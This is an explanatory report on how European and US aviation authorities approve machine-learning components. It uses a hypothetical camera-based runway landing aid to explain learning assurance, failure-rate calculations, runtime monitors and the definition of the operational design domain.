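# Detecting and responding to harmful behaviour of machine-learning systems in aviation

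## How machine learning is approved for aviation, and why approval is not enough

Machine learning is a way of building software by training a mathematical model on examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Aircraft manufacturers and air traffic service providers want to use it for tasks that nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as finding a runway in a camera image. An aviation authority must approve such a system before safety can depend on it. In Europe, this is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and in the United States, it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

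Approval is based on evidence gathered before the system enters service. Afterwards, airports change their lighting, sensors age, gaps in the training data become apparent, and somebody may attack the system. A component that passed every test can then start to reduce safety. Somebody has to detect this and respond, whatever the cause.

### The learned component

A hypothetical landing aid uses a camera in the aircraft's nose to film the ground ahead during an approach. Software crops and rescales each frame. A neural network, which is a model built from layers of simple numerical units, then estimates where the corners of the runway lie in the frame, and more software converts those corners into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Only the network is trained, but its output is useless without the processing on either side, so engineers assess all of these parts together as a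 learned component, which EASA calls an AI/ML constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation on the standard that these two industry bodies are drafting, gives a matching definition of one or more models and the data processing they need, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes".

Real projects have been similar to the example. One use case in EASA's machine-learning guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), is a visual landing guidance system that the agency studied with the company Daedalean.

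To get ordinary aviation software approved, developers write down what the system must do, break that into requirements detailed enough to program from, write the code, and document which requirement each piece of code implements and which test exercised it. Code that traces back to no requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for. The standard governing this process is called DO-178C in America and ED-12C in Europe.

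The landing aid's network breaks this chain in the middle. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by the training procedure, and no engineer can point to the weights that serve the requirement to find the runway in light rain. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer for the 2025 European Rotorcraft Forum, describes the effects on the rest of the process. Testers of ordinary code measure how much of it their tests have run, because the parts that no test reached may contain errors. In a neural network, every unit takes some part in computing every output, so one test image can yield 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing. Moving the network from the powerful computers used for training to the small ones on board can also introduce slight differences in the results.

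Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, though they also list sensitivity to small disturbances among the things a developer must test. But this consistency comes from correlations in the training images, and nobody wrote those correlations down beforehand for an authority to check. EASA had identified this problem by 2021. Aviation Today (2021) quoted it as saying that the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs adequately "on unseen operational data".

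### Learning assurance

The amount of evidence an authority wants depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Safety engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out the effect of each way a function could fail. The severity of the worst effect sets the assurance level of the items that perform the function. For airborne software, the levels are A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety); air traffic systems have their own scales.

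EASA adds learning assurance for learned components. This is all the planned and systematic work done to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and generalise, which means performing well on inputs not used in training.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements of the whole system to the code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger assemblies. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. For the landing aid, the second V starts with requirements on accuracy and data. The developers gather images, record where each came from, check that the labels mark the true runway corners, and look for missing conditions. They divide the images into training, tuning and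 final test sets, and document each training run so that they can trace how any version of the model was produced. Then they measure the trained model on images it has never processed. Under the objective that EASA numbered LM-04 in Issue 2, they must also quantify generalisation by giving a bound on how much worse the model may do on new images than on its training images. Finally, they convert the model for the onboard computer, show that the conversion has not degraded it, and continue with the usual software, hardware and system tests.

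LM-04 is the hardest of these steps to satisfy. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe satisfying it through a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, and researchers in MLEAP, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme, have looked for practical ways to do so. The list of objectives is also not settled. Waller's November 2025 slide presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, shows EASA moving over-reliance on AI from the ethics objectives to human factors.

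A performance figure holds only under stated conditions, which EASA defines at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions for the whole system. For the landing aid, these might be daytime approaches to paved runways at a list of airports. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions for the learned component. Engineers define it parameter by parameter in terms of the network's input, such as the brightness of the image, the distance to the runway, the runway's angle in the frame and dirt on the lens. An approach can be inside the OD while low sun on a wet surface puts the image outside the ODD.

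Developers train the model on the ground, and its weights stay fixed after approval until the authority accepts a new version. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls this "learned" AI, as distinct from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Fixing the weights lets the authority examine the same model that will be used in flight. But if the model in a landing aid has a flaw that causes a mistake at one airport, it will keep making that mistake there until someone replaces it.

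### How much may depend on the model

Besides the severity of a failure, EASA classifies systems by how much they leave to the human. Its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities gives four levels (EASA, 2026). Level 0 systems gather and analyse information automatically, with no direct user and no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, as the landing aid would if it drew the runway on a display while the pilot flew. Level 2 systems decide or act themselves under human oversight, as the landing aid would if it steered through the autopilot while the crew watched and could take over. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time.

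Approval is also limited by assurance level. EASA will at first accept only learned components that contain no item at level A or B and whose developers used offline supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples before service. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to thin operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Developers also cannot use the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard if the hazard assessment yields a level above C, or above its equivalents for air traffic systems. A learned component does not qualify for a lower level merely because it is a small part of a larger system.

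This cap limits which versions of the landing aid are possible. A version that guided an aircraft to touchdown in fog, with nothing else to catch a mistake, would exceed the cap. A version used only when the crew can see the runway and check the display against it might be assigned level C or D. The cap therefore limits the harm that one wrong output can do, but a major failure at level C can still significantly reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload at a bad moment.

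### Rules in force and rules in draft

As of December 2026, none of the general texts that EASA, the FAA or the standards bodies have written specifically for learned components is binding by itself. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law and has been in force since August 2024, but it affects aviation mainly through the aviation rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Those new rules are still being developed.

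In the meantime, the guidance becomes binding one project at a time. EASA wrote that Concept Paper Issue 2 does not amount to "definitive or detailed guidance", but it can still apply the paper to a particular certification through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the authority and one applicant will settle a novel question. A special condition goes further by adding a requirement where existing rules did not foresee the technology. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is one such special condition, and it draws on the first issue of EASA's concept paper. An applicant who accepts such terms has to meet them, even if the guidance they are based on is not definitive.

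EASA began the general European rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to add the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules final decisions on three of the rulemaking task's four parts for 2027 and EASA's formal opinion on the last part for 2028.

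EASA also released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue extends to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, and is the last concept paper planned in the agency's current roadmap. As a consultation draft, it has even less standing than Issue 2.

The SAE and EUROCAE standard, to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, has been delayed repeatedly. In August 2025 the drafting committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the supporting information and use cases due in June 2027. Publication will not make the standard compulsory. Its influence will depend on whether authorities recognise it as an acceptable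 way to show compliance, as EASA and the FAA did with DO-178C and ED-12C.

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down, with guidance first and approvals afterwards, and the FAA's approach bottom-up. The FAA agrees that conventional methods fall short, and warns on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But it prefers to learn from individual applications, which it settles through issue papers, its counterpart to the Certification Review Item. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft certification policy, so no general policy on learned components was open for comment.

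Its best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network, at level D, and submitted a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Part of this account comes from Cofer, who works for Collins, the applicant. The case is also easier than that of the landing aid, because the old algorithm can supply a reference answer for any input, whereas no algorithm gives the right runway position for every possible image.

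The two authorities also disagree about what the evidence should describe. The FAA objects that the SAE and EUROCAE draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and its behaviour inside and outside the ODD. EASA is more concerned about the draft's timing and scope, including whether it will continue to cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft.

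The FAA's position is stronger on one point after approval, because engineers can check an expected error rate against service data, which they cannot do with a record of careful data handling. If something goes wrong, though, they need that record to find out which images or labels caused the error. An authority that intends to monitor a learned component throughout its life therefore needs both the error rate and the record. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA sat in the rulemaking group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, so the two positions may be closer than they appear.

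### From one approval to the next

Approving a learned component involves accepting some errors. According to the SAE and EUROCAE slides, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Testing before service can set only a loose upper limit on how often the errors occur. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of flying *n* independent test approaches without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that a certain error happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches, a developer would therefore need about 300,000 test approaches without that error.

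Even that result would hold only while the approaches in service resembled the ones in the test. They may change gradually, which is called distribution shift, or suddenly, as when an airport installs new lights overnight. EASA's 2026 conference paper lists changes in operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates among the things that can disrupt such systems, and adds that people may trust the output too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other questions, how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

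A workable process for the landing aid starts before approval, when the developer and the authority agree how large an error in runway position counts as harmful and how often it may occur. In flight, a runtime monitor checks the images and the network's output, and flags when the crew should not rely on the model. The fallback function then removes the guidance from the display, and the crew continue on other instruments or break off the landing. The aircraft records the event. Analysts repeatedly check such records from the whole fleet against the safety case, the argument on which approval was based. This is called continuous safety assessment. Suppose they find that errors cluster at an airport that has changed its lighting. If the authority concludes that the product no longer meets the required level of safety, which is called an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive,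 a mandatory order that might forbid use of the landing aid there. Meanwhile, the developer revises the data requirements, retrains the model, repeats the verification and applies for approval of the new version.

The steps in this loop take very different amounts of time. A monitor has seconds to act, because an error in the runway's estimated position matters most just before touchdown. The monitor can act only on the errors it detects, and finding the ones it misses takes months of fleet data. With 200,000 approaches a year, 2 model errors in every 10,000 approaches and a monitor that catches 95% of those errors, the landing aid would produce only about 2 undetected errors a year, too few for any single crew or airline to see a pattern. Changing the model's behaviour takes a design cycle, with new requirements, images and training, and another approval. Until the new version is in service,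 the fleet flies with the old one, under any limits the manufacturer or the authority has set.

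## Deciding in advance what counts as harmful behaviour

Analysts can tell that a landing aid has become less safe only if someone recorded beforehand how often it was expected to be wrong, and by how much. Those figures come from the initial safety assessment, which engineers carry out while designing the system. EASA asks for this assessment in Issue 2 of its concept paper, under Objective SA-01, which applies to every system with a learned component and covers any risk that machine learning adds. EASA is still concerned about the link between a model's test results and the safety of the aircraft, and in September 2026 it suggested that authorities ask applicants how their evidence connects to the safety assessment.

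Engineers give hardware a failure rate because it breaks at random. They do not normally give software one, because code either contains a mistake or does not, and they rely on careful development to keep mistakes out. A trained model will sometimes be wrong even if its developers did everything right, so the calculation of failure probability has to include its error rate too. EASA gives a nine-step example of how this might work.

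### Ways to fail

The example first describes exactly what the model's inputs and outputs are and what the ordinary software around it does. In the landing aid, the network takes a cropped frame and outputs the runway's corners. The software then compares successive frames and rejects impossible shapes before converting the corners into a position.

The next step is to list the component's failure modes, meaning the distinct ways it can fail, and how anyone would notice each one. The landing aid has three failure modes.

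| Failure mode | What the crew see | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Runway misplaced | Believable guidance to the wrong place | Major |
| Runway missed | No guidance, although the runway is in view | Minor |
| Late output | Guidance that was correct a moment ago | Major if displayed, minor if the software discards it |

Misplacing the runway is worse than failing to detect it because the crew have no reason to distrust the display. A late output can mislead them in the same way. At 70 metres per second, a delay of half a second puts the aircraft 35 metres from where the display shows it. If the software checks the time stamp on each frame and discards old frames, a late output has the same effect as failing to detect the runway.

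*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, ranks the failures of a similar system in the same order. That system helps helicopters align with the runway, using a network that predicts how latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds. Misleading guidance is classed as a major failure, for which the probability of random hardware failures is limited to 10⁻⁵. Loss of guidance is classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³. For the landing aid, suppose the authority accepts at most 1 undetected misplacement in 100,000 approaches.

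### How wrong is too wrong

EASA's third and fourth steps are to choose a metric with a provisional threshold and work out how the metric translates into the probability of a failure mode. The usual metrics for a model that estimates a quantity translate poorly into that probability. A mean error of 2 metres could come from a model that is always 2 metres off, or from one that is nearly perfect except for an occasional error of 200 metres.

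Dalla Corte instead uses the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a safety threshold. If the threshold is set where an error becomes a failure, and the test data represent real operations, the exceedance rate estimates the probability of failure. Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, similarly link performance metrics directly to a failure mode for models that choose between two answers.

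Dalla Corte would take the threshold from a regulation if one applies, otherwise from the tolerance of an equivalent conventional system, and only as a last resort from engineering judgement agreed with the authority. For the helicopter aid, he starts from a navigation standard of 0.3 nautical miles and arrives at a tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres. That is several times the width of a runway, so a threshold taken from approach navigation would be of little use for a landing aid near the ground. For the landing aid, the developer and the authority might agree on a threshold of 10 metres of sideways error.

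They must also agree on what to count. Dalla Corte proposes that, when the worst failure is major, no more than 5% of a model's outputs may exceed the threshold, less a margin for new data. This is much looser than the hardware limit of 10⁻⁵. At five outputs a second, a model with a 5% rate is practically certain to exceed the threshold at least once in an hour of use. He applies the 5% limit to the model alone, which is to be combined with monitors, fallback functions and human oversight. The safety of the whole system then depends on whether one bad output is enough to cause a failure or it takes a run of them. The landing aid avoids the problem by counting whole approaches. An approach counts as one error if the position sent to the display is more than 10 metres off for long enough to mislead the crew.

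### From known data to new data

A model usually performs better on its training data than on new data. Its average error on the training data is the in-sample error (E_in), and its average error over all the inputs it could meet in service is the out-of-sample error (E_out). The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. If the landing aid misplaces the runway in 1 of 10,000 approaches in its training data and in 2 of 10,000 approaches in service, the gap is 1 in 10,000.

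Developers cannot measure E_out, the model's error rate on new data in service, before the system enters service. They can only bound the gap between E_out and the error rate on known data, using either the model's complexity or its results on data held back from training. In EASA's fifth and sixth steps, the applicant uses this bound as a margin when recalculating the probability of each failure mode. If the safety assessment allows 2 errors in 10,000 approaches and the gap could be as large as 1 in 10,000, the model must make no more than 1 error in 10,000 on the known data. If the margin is so large that no model could meet the requirement, the applicant can constrain the training further or change the system's design.

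The margin can easily become that large. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that, to keep the chance of a gap larger than ε below δ, a developer needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and δ at 1 in 1,000, n is about 380 million approaches, which would take the landing aid's fleet 1,900 years to fly. The inequality is so demanding because it makes no use of the fact that the error is rare. Counting errors directly is far cheaper. About 15,000 test approaches without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2 in 10,000. But a model that only just met the limit would have about a 5% chance of getting through them without one.

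### What happens after the network

The seventh step is to analyse how the software that processes the network's outputs changes the failure probabilities. It usually lowers them, because it can combine many outputs before anything reaches the crew. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this effect to derive a requirement on the network from a safety target.

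Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, and a network detects No Entry signs so that the system can warn the crew. The pilots are also watching for the signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole, allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this figure to a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

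The system has time to examine 12 images of a sign, and it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. It fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This equals the target when *p* is about 0.124. Pai makes 0.124 the limit on the network's generalisation error and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing. At 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. So a network that misses one image in ten could be good enough for a component that must not miss one sign in 5,000.

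The number of test images needed can also be calculated. Pai allows a gap of 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this requires 26,393 independent samples. That is feasible, unlike the 380 million approaches for the landing aid, because the network's permitted error rate is much higher.

The weak point is the assumption that the network misses images independently. Twelve images taken a fraction of a second apart show the same sign in the same light, so if the network misses the sign in one of them, it will probably miss it in the next. A network might miss every image of one sign in ten, perhaps because those signs are dirty, and detect the sign in every other image. Its miss rate per image would be 0.1, as required, but the system would fail at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate.

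Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He argues that the assumption of independence is used only to write the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic sequences of images. One of those requirements is the original target for the whole component, which the network in the example would plainly fail. The method is therefore sound if the developer tests whole sequences, but the miss rate per image is weak evidence of safety by itself. Pai also leaves out false detections, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

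### Where the errors are

The same problem affects any average taken over the ODD. Suppose that the sun is low and the runway wet in 2% of the landing aid's approaches, or 4,000 a year, and that 30 of its 40 yearly misplacements happen in these conditions. The error rate is then 1 in 133 in these conditions and 1 in 19,600 in the other 196,000 approaches. The overall rate of 1 in 5,000 is correct but describes neither situation, and a crew landing on a wet runway in low sun faces a risk nearly 40 times the average.

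In EASA's eighth step, the applicant looks for such regions by studying high-error cases in the development data and working out which parts of the ODD they come from. The applicant then changes the design, restricts use or adds another protection.

Dalla Corte turns this into a numerical requirement. Before choosing a model, the developer divides the ODD into conditions such as time of day and visibility, and calculates the exceedance rate in each. In his made-up example, the rate is 0.3% by day with visibility above 5 kilometres, and 4.8% at night with visibility below 1 kilometre. The average over all six conditions, weighted by the number of samples, is 0.8%. If the worst failure is major, he allows up to 7.5% in the worst conditions, on the grounds that aircraft spend little time in them. If a model exceeds the limit, the developer must either develop it further or remove those conditions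 from the ODD.

His example also shows how hard this is to verify. The worst condition has only 96 samples, about 5 of them over the threshold, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 12%. Dalla Corte adds no margin for this uncertainty, partly because collecting more samples of rare conditions would make the dataset less representative of normal operations. A developer could avoid that problem by testing each rare condition on a separate, larger dataset and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs. Without such a test, 4.8% is weak evidence that the model meets a limit of 7.5%.

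### Two kinds of uncertainty

How the developer should respond to a bad region depends on why the model fails there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, the training data may contain hardly any wet runways in low sun, or the ODD may not mention them. More data of the right kind can reduce this uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or imprecise labels. If glare has wiped out the runway's edges in an image, more images like it will not recover them, although a better camera might capture them.

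EASA addresses epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, where developers check that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). Applicants should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, then assess what remains at the level of the whole system. If that assessment must be quantitative, they must account for the remaining uncertainty in a way that does not compromise safety.

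Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are not always easy to tell apart. Dalla Corte lists wind as an aleatory uncertainty for the helicopter aid, because the network was trained without explicit wind data. But his remedy is to supply those data, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from missing information and is at least partly epistemic. The label matters because, in his process, safety engineers do not have to find a remedy in the safety assessment for anything classed as epistemic. A problem may go unsolved if the safety engineers and the data engineers each think it belongs to the other group.

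### When the model and the monitor fail together

The developer can now calculate how many errors will reach the crew. The model misplaces the runway with a probability of 0.0002 per approach, and the runtime monitor misses 5% of those errors:

0.0002 × 0.05 = 0.00001

In a year of 200,000 approaches, the model makes 40 errors. The monitor catches 38 and misses 2, which is 1 undetected error in 100,000 approaches. This rate only just meets the authority's limit, but the calculation assumes that the crew notices none of the errors, although they might notice some by looking out of the window.

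The multiplication is valid only if 5% is the monitor's miss rate on the model's real errors. A developer might instead test the monitor by taking images from a normal mix of approaches and artificially shifting the runway position. Suppose the monitor misses 4% of these planted errors in ordinary conditions and 50% in low sun on a wet runway. Only 2% of approaches take place in those conditions, so its average miss rate in the test is about 5%. But 30 of the model's 40 real errors occur in low sun on a wet runway. The monitor would miss 15 of them and perhaps one of the other 10, so the crew would receive about 15 undetected errors a year instead of 2. In the worst case, the monitor would fail every time the model did, and the crew would receive all 40.

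Glare that hides the runway from the landing aid's network can also confuse a monitor that uses the same camera, and two networks trained on the same images may have the same gaps. EASA therefore tells applicants who rely on duplication to check that the supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. For the landing aid, this means testing the monitor on the model's mistakes. These mistakes are rare, so the developer may need a very large number of approaches to collect enough of them.

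In the ninth step, the applicant derives safety requirements from the earlier steps. The landing aid's requirements would include at most 2 misplacements in 10,000 approaches, a limit for each difficult condition, a monitor that catches 95% of the model's own errors, and a maximum age for any displayed position. Analysts later compare the fleet's data with these figures.

### Can a model have a failure probability?

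One could object that these probabilities have no proper basis. Once developers have fixed a network's weights, it always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are not random in the way that a wire breaking is. The standards for conventional software do not use failure probabilities. In a footnote, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

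Pai replies that the randomness is in the inputs. The network always fails on certain images, so it fails as often as those images appear. For a model whose output is either right or wrong, he shows that the generalisation error equals the probability of failure.

The argument is correct, but the probability depends on the operating conditions as well as the model. If airlines began to use the landing aid at more airports with runways that face the evening sun, and the share of approaches in low sun on a wet runway rose from 2% to 4%, the same model would make about 70 errors a year instead of 40. Pai accepts that the probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. The applicant has to predict that distribution before approval, and testing on existing data cannot show that the prediction is right.

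EASA leaves the question open and takes a conservative approach, as existing guidance does when the failure rates of ordinary components are imprecise. If an applicant needs a probability, the performance metrics must give a cautious estimate of it, and the risk must be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system. EASA's initial refusal of learned components at levels A and B also keeps them out of the functions where a wrong estimate would do the most harm. If the estimate for the landing aid were ten times too low, the fleet would have 20 undetected errors a year instead of 2. That would be a serious failure of the assessment, but the crews would still be flying in daylight with the runway in view.

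## Defining the conditions in which the system may be used

An error rate of 2 in 10,000 approaches means little unless we know which approaches it covers. Under Objective CO-04 in Issue 2, EASA asks the applicant to define the operational domain (OD) of the whole system when describing how crews will use it. Under Objective DA-03, the applicant refines the OD into the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component and traces each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. Developers then collect training and test data to match the ODD, so a mistake in the ODD affects all the later work.

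### From the whole system to the network

Pilots and airlines have to understand the OD, so it can use ordinary terms such as "daytime". The network receives only the pixels of a camera image, so engineers have to restate each condition in terms of what affects those pixels. The example below uses invented figures to show how this might look for the landing aid.

| Parameter | OD of the whole system | ODD of the learned component |
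|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | Final 6 km of the approach | 0.1 to 6 km |
| Glide angle | 2.7° to 3.3° | 2.5° to 3.5° |
| Visibility | At least 5 km | At least 5 km |
| Sun | Daytime | At least 5° above the horizon |
| Runway surface | Paved, at least 45 metres wide | Asphalt or concrete, dry or wet, no snow or ice |
| Markings | As published for the listed airports | White threshold and edge markings, at least 80% intact |
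| Camera | Working | At most 2% of the lens obscured, at most 1.5 pixels of blur |

The ODD is often narrower than the OD. In the last 100 metres, the near corners of the runway fall below the camera frame, so the network can no longer be relied on and the crew land by eye. EASA also occasionally allows the ODD to have a wider range than the OD if this improves the model. For example, training on glide angles from 2.5° to 3.5° means that an approach at 3.3° is not at the very edge of the training range.

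Some parameters exist only in the ODD. EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in a camera. Other parameters take a different form in the ODD than in the OD. Distance, for example, matters to the network because it determines how large the runway appears. If the camera has 100 pixels per degree, a runway 45 metres wide is 43 pixels across at 6 km, but a runway 30 metres wide shrinks to that size at only 4 km. The OD in the table therefore needs a minimum runway width.

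### Limits that depend on each other

Each limit in the table stands alone, so an image taken 5 km from the runway in 6 km visibility lies inside the ODD. Haze makes that combination much harder than either value suggests. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5% of the contrast between the runway and its surroundings remains, the share that remains at distance *d* is

0.05^(*d*/*V*).

At a distance of half the visibility, 22% of the contrast remains. At 5 km in 6 km visibility, only 8% remains. If the network needs at least 22%, the ODD must limit the distance *d* to half the visibility *V* (*d* ≤ *V*/2). The aid could then start working at 6 km when the visibility is 12 km, but only at 2.5 km when it is 5 km. EASA calls such limits correlated ranges and expects applicants to define them, where appropriate, in both the OD and the ODD.

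Without the rule, the two ranges form a box. For visibilities between 5 and 12 km, about 30% of the box breaks the rule. The training data probably contain few images from that part, because labellers cannot mark runway corners hidden by haze. The network will still give an answer there, but no training example has shaped it. If three separate pairs of parameters were linked this strongly, the ODD ought to exclude about 65% of the combinations in the box.

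### A parameter left out

Suppose an airport paves a strip 25 metres wide along one side of its runway, and the network mistakes the strip for part of the runway. The estimated centreline moves 12.5 metres sideways, which exceeds the 10-metre threshold for a harmful error. The ODD does not mention pavement beside the runway. In service, the aid would repeatedly make the same mistake on approaches to that runway, in good light and with every listed parameter in range. An in-flight ODD monitor would not help, because it can check only the listed parameters.

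*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that makes such omissions less likely. Developers first describe how people will use the system, including what happens outside its limits. They derive the OD from these scenarios and sort it into fixed surroundings, environmental conditions, and moving objects, including the aircraft itself. They then break the system into functions to identify what the learned component does.

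To build the operational design domain (ODD), engineers select the entries in the operational domain (OD) that matter to the machine-learning component's function. They restate these entries as the component perceives them, add the characteristics of the sensors, draw a diagram of the objects involved and their properties, and check existing standards and datasets for anything missing. Experts review the result. Each entry in the finished table has space for the source of the data and their expected distribution, so that engineers can later compare data from service with that distribution.

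Werner and colleagues tried the procedure on PyCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of collisions. It uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice, with separate components for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. The OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the vertical component needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so they can close a 10,000-foot gap within the component's 60-second prediction period. The ODD therefore covers altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet, whether the other aircraft is above or below.

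The procedure's developers judged that it fully met 8 of 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the other 3. An earlier ODD for a similar system, from the MLEAP project, had only six parameters. It left out the type of aircraft, so helicopters could have entered the data unnoticed. The new procedure found more parameters, but it may not have found all of them. Some values in the resulting ODD are unrealistic. It sets the pilot's reaction time at 0 seconds, as earlier research had done, but no real crew can react instantly.

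Testing can catch an omission that no expert thought of if the test includes runways the network never trained on. In EASA's use case on Daedalean's landing system, the developers split their data with this in mind. The test's coverage depends on the number of new airports, because every approach to the same runway has the same surroundings. If 5% of airports have a misleading strip of pavement, a test at 20 new airports has a 36% chance of including none of them, however many approaches the developer flies at each. The developer would need 59 new airports to get that chance below 5%.

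### A range drawn too wide

The table allows a wet runway and a sun 5° above the horizon. The landing aid can handle either condition alone, but makes most of its errors when they occur together. In service, this fault looks different from a missing parameter because the errors are concentrated in one part of the ODD, which can be identified from the recorded values. If "low" means below 15°, a rule that the sun must be at least 15° above the horizon when the runway is wet would prevent 30 of the 40 yearly errors, but would also make the aid unavailable for 4,000 approaches a year.

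Experts may not know where to draw such lines, and the table format of Werner and colleagues cannot record them. It gives only the full range of each parameter, so it cannot include even the rule linking distance to visibility. An alternative is to draw the boundary around recorded data. The simplest such boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every data point. It excludes the empty corners of the box but includes any gap in the middle of the data.

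Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, follow the data more closely. Their algorithm sets some records aside for calibration and removes duplicates from the rest. It then centres a bell-shaped function on each remaining record, with a value of 1 at the record and values approaching 0 further away. The typical gap between neighbouring records determines the widths, and isolated records get narrower functions. If αᵢ(*x*) is the value of function *i* under conditions *x*, and there are *N* records, the overall score is

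α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

The score is high near any record and low far from all of them. Developers can also supply records they know to be outside the ODD. The algorithm then narrows the most influential functions until the score at each of these records falls below a set limit. Finally, it uses the records set aside to choose a cut-off that excludes at most an agreed share of valid conditions.

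The main test used vertical and horizontal collision avoidance systems whose ODDs were already known. For the vertical system, the algorithm built its boundary from 622,110 recorded states. More than 99.9% of the test points it accepted were inside the known ODD, compared with 79% if it had accepted every point. But it accepted only 63% of the points that belonged inside, even at the most lenient cut-off, and 59% when the agreed share of wrong exclusions was 10%. The recorded states did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

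Christensen and colleagues also cut a hole in the data by removing states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the hole. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given the removed states as examples of what to exclude.

For the landing aid, such a boundary would exclude distant runways in haze if the training data contained none, but it would include low sun on wet runways if the data contained plenty of them, even if the system made errors there. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, their ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The developer would have to find the errors first and mark those conditions as outside the boundary. The boundary could also wrongly exclude ordinary approaches. If the developer calibrated it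 on whole approaches and accepted 10% wrong exclusions, crews could lose the guidance on 20,000 ordinary approaches a year.

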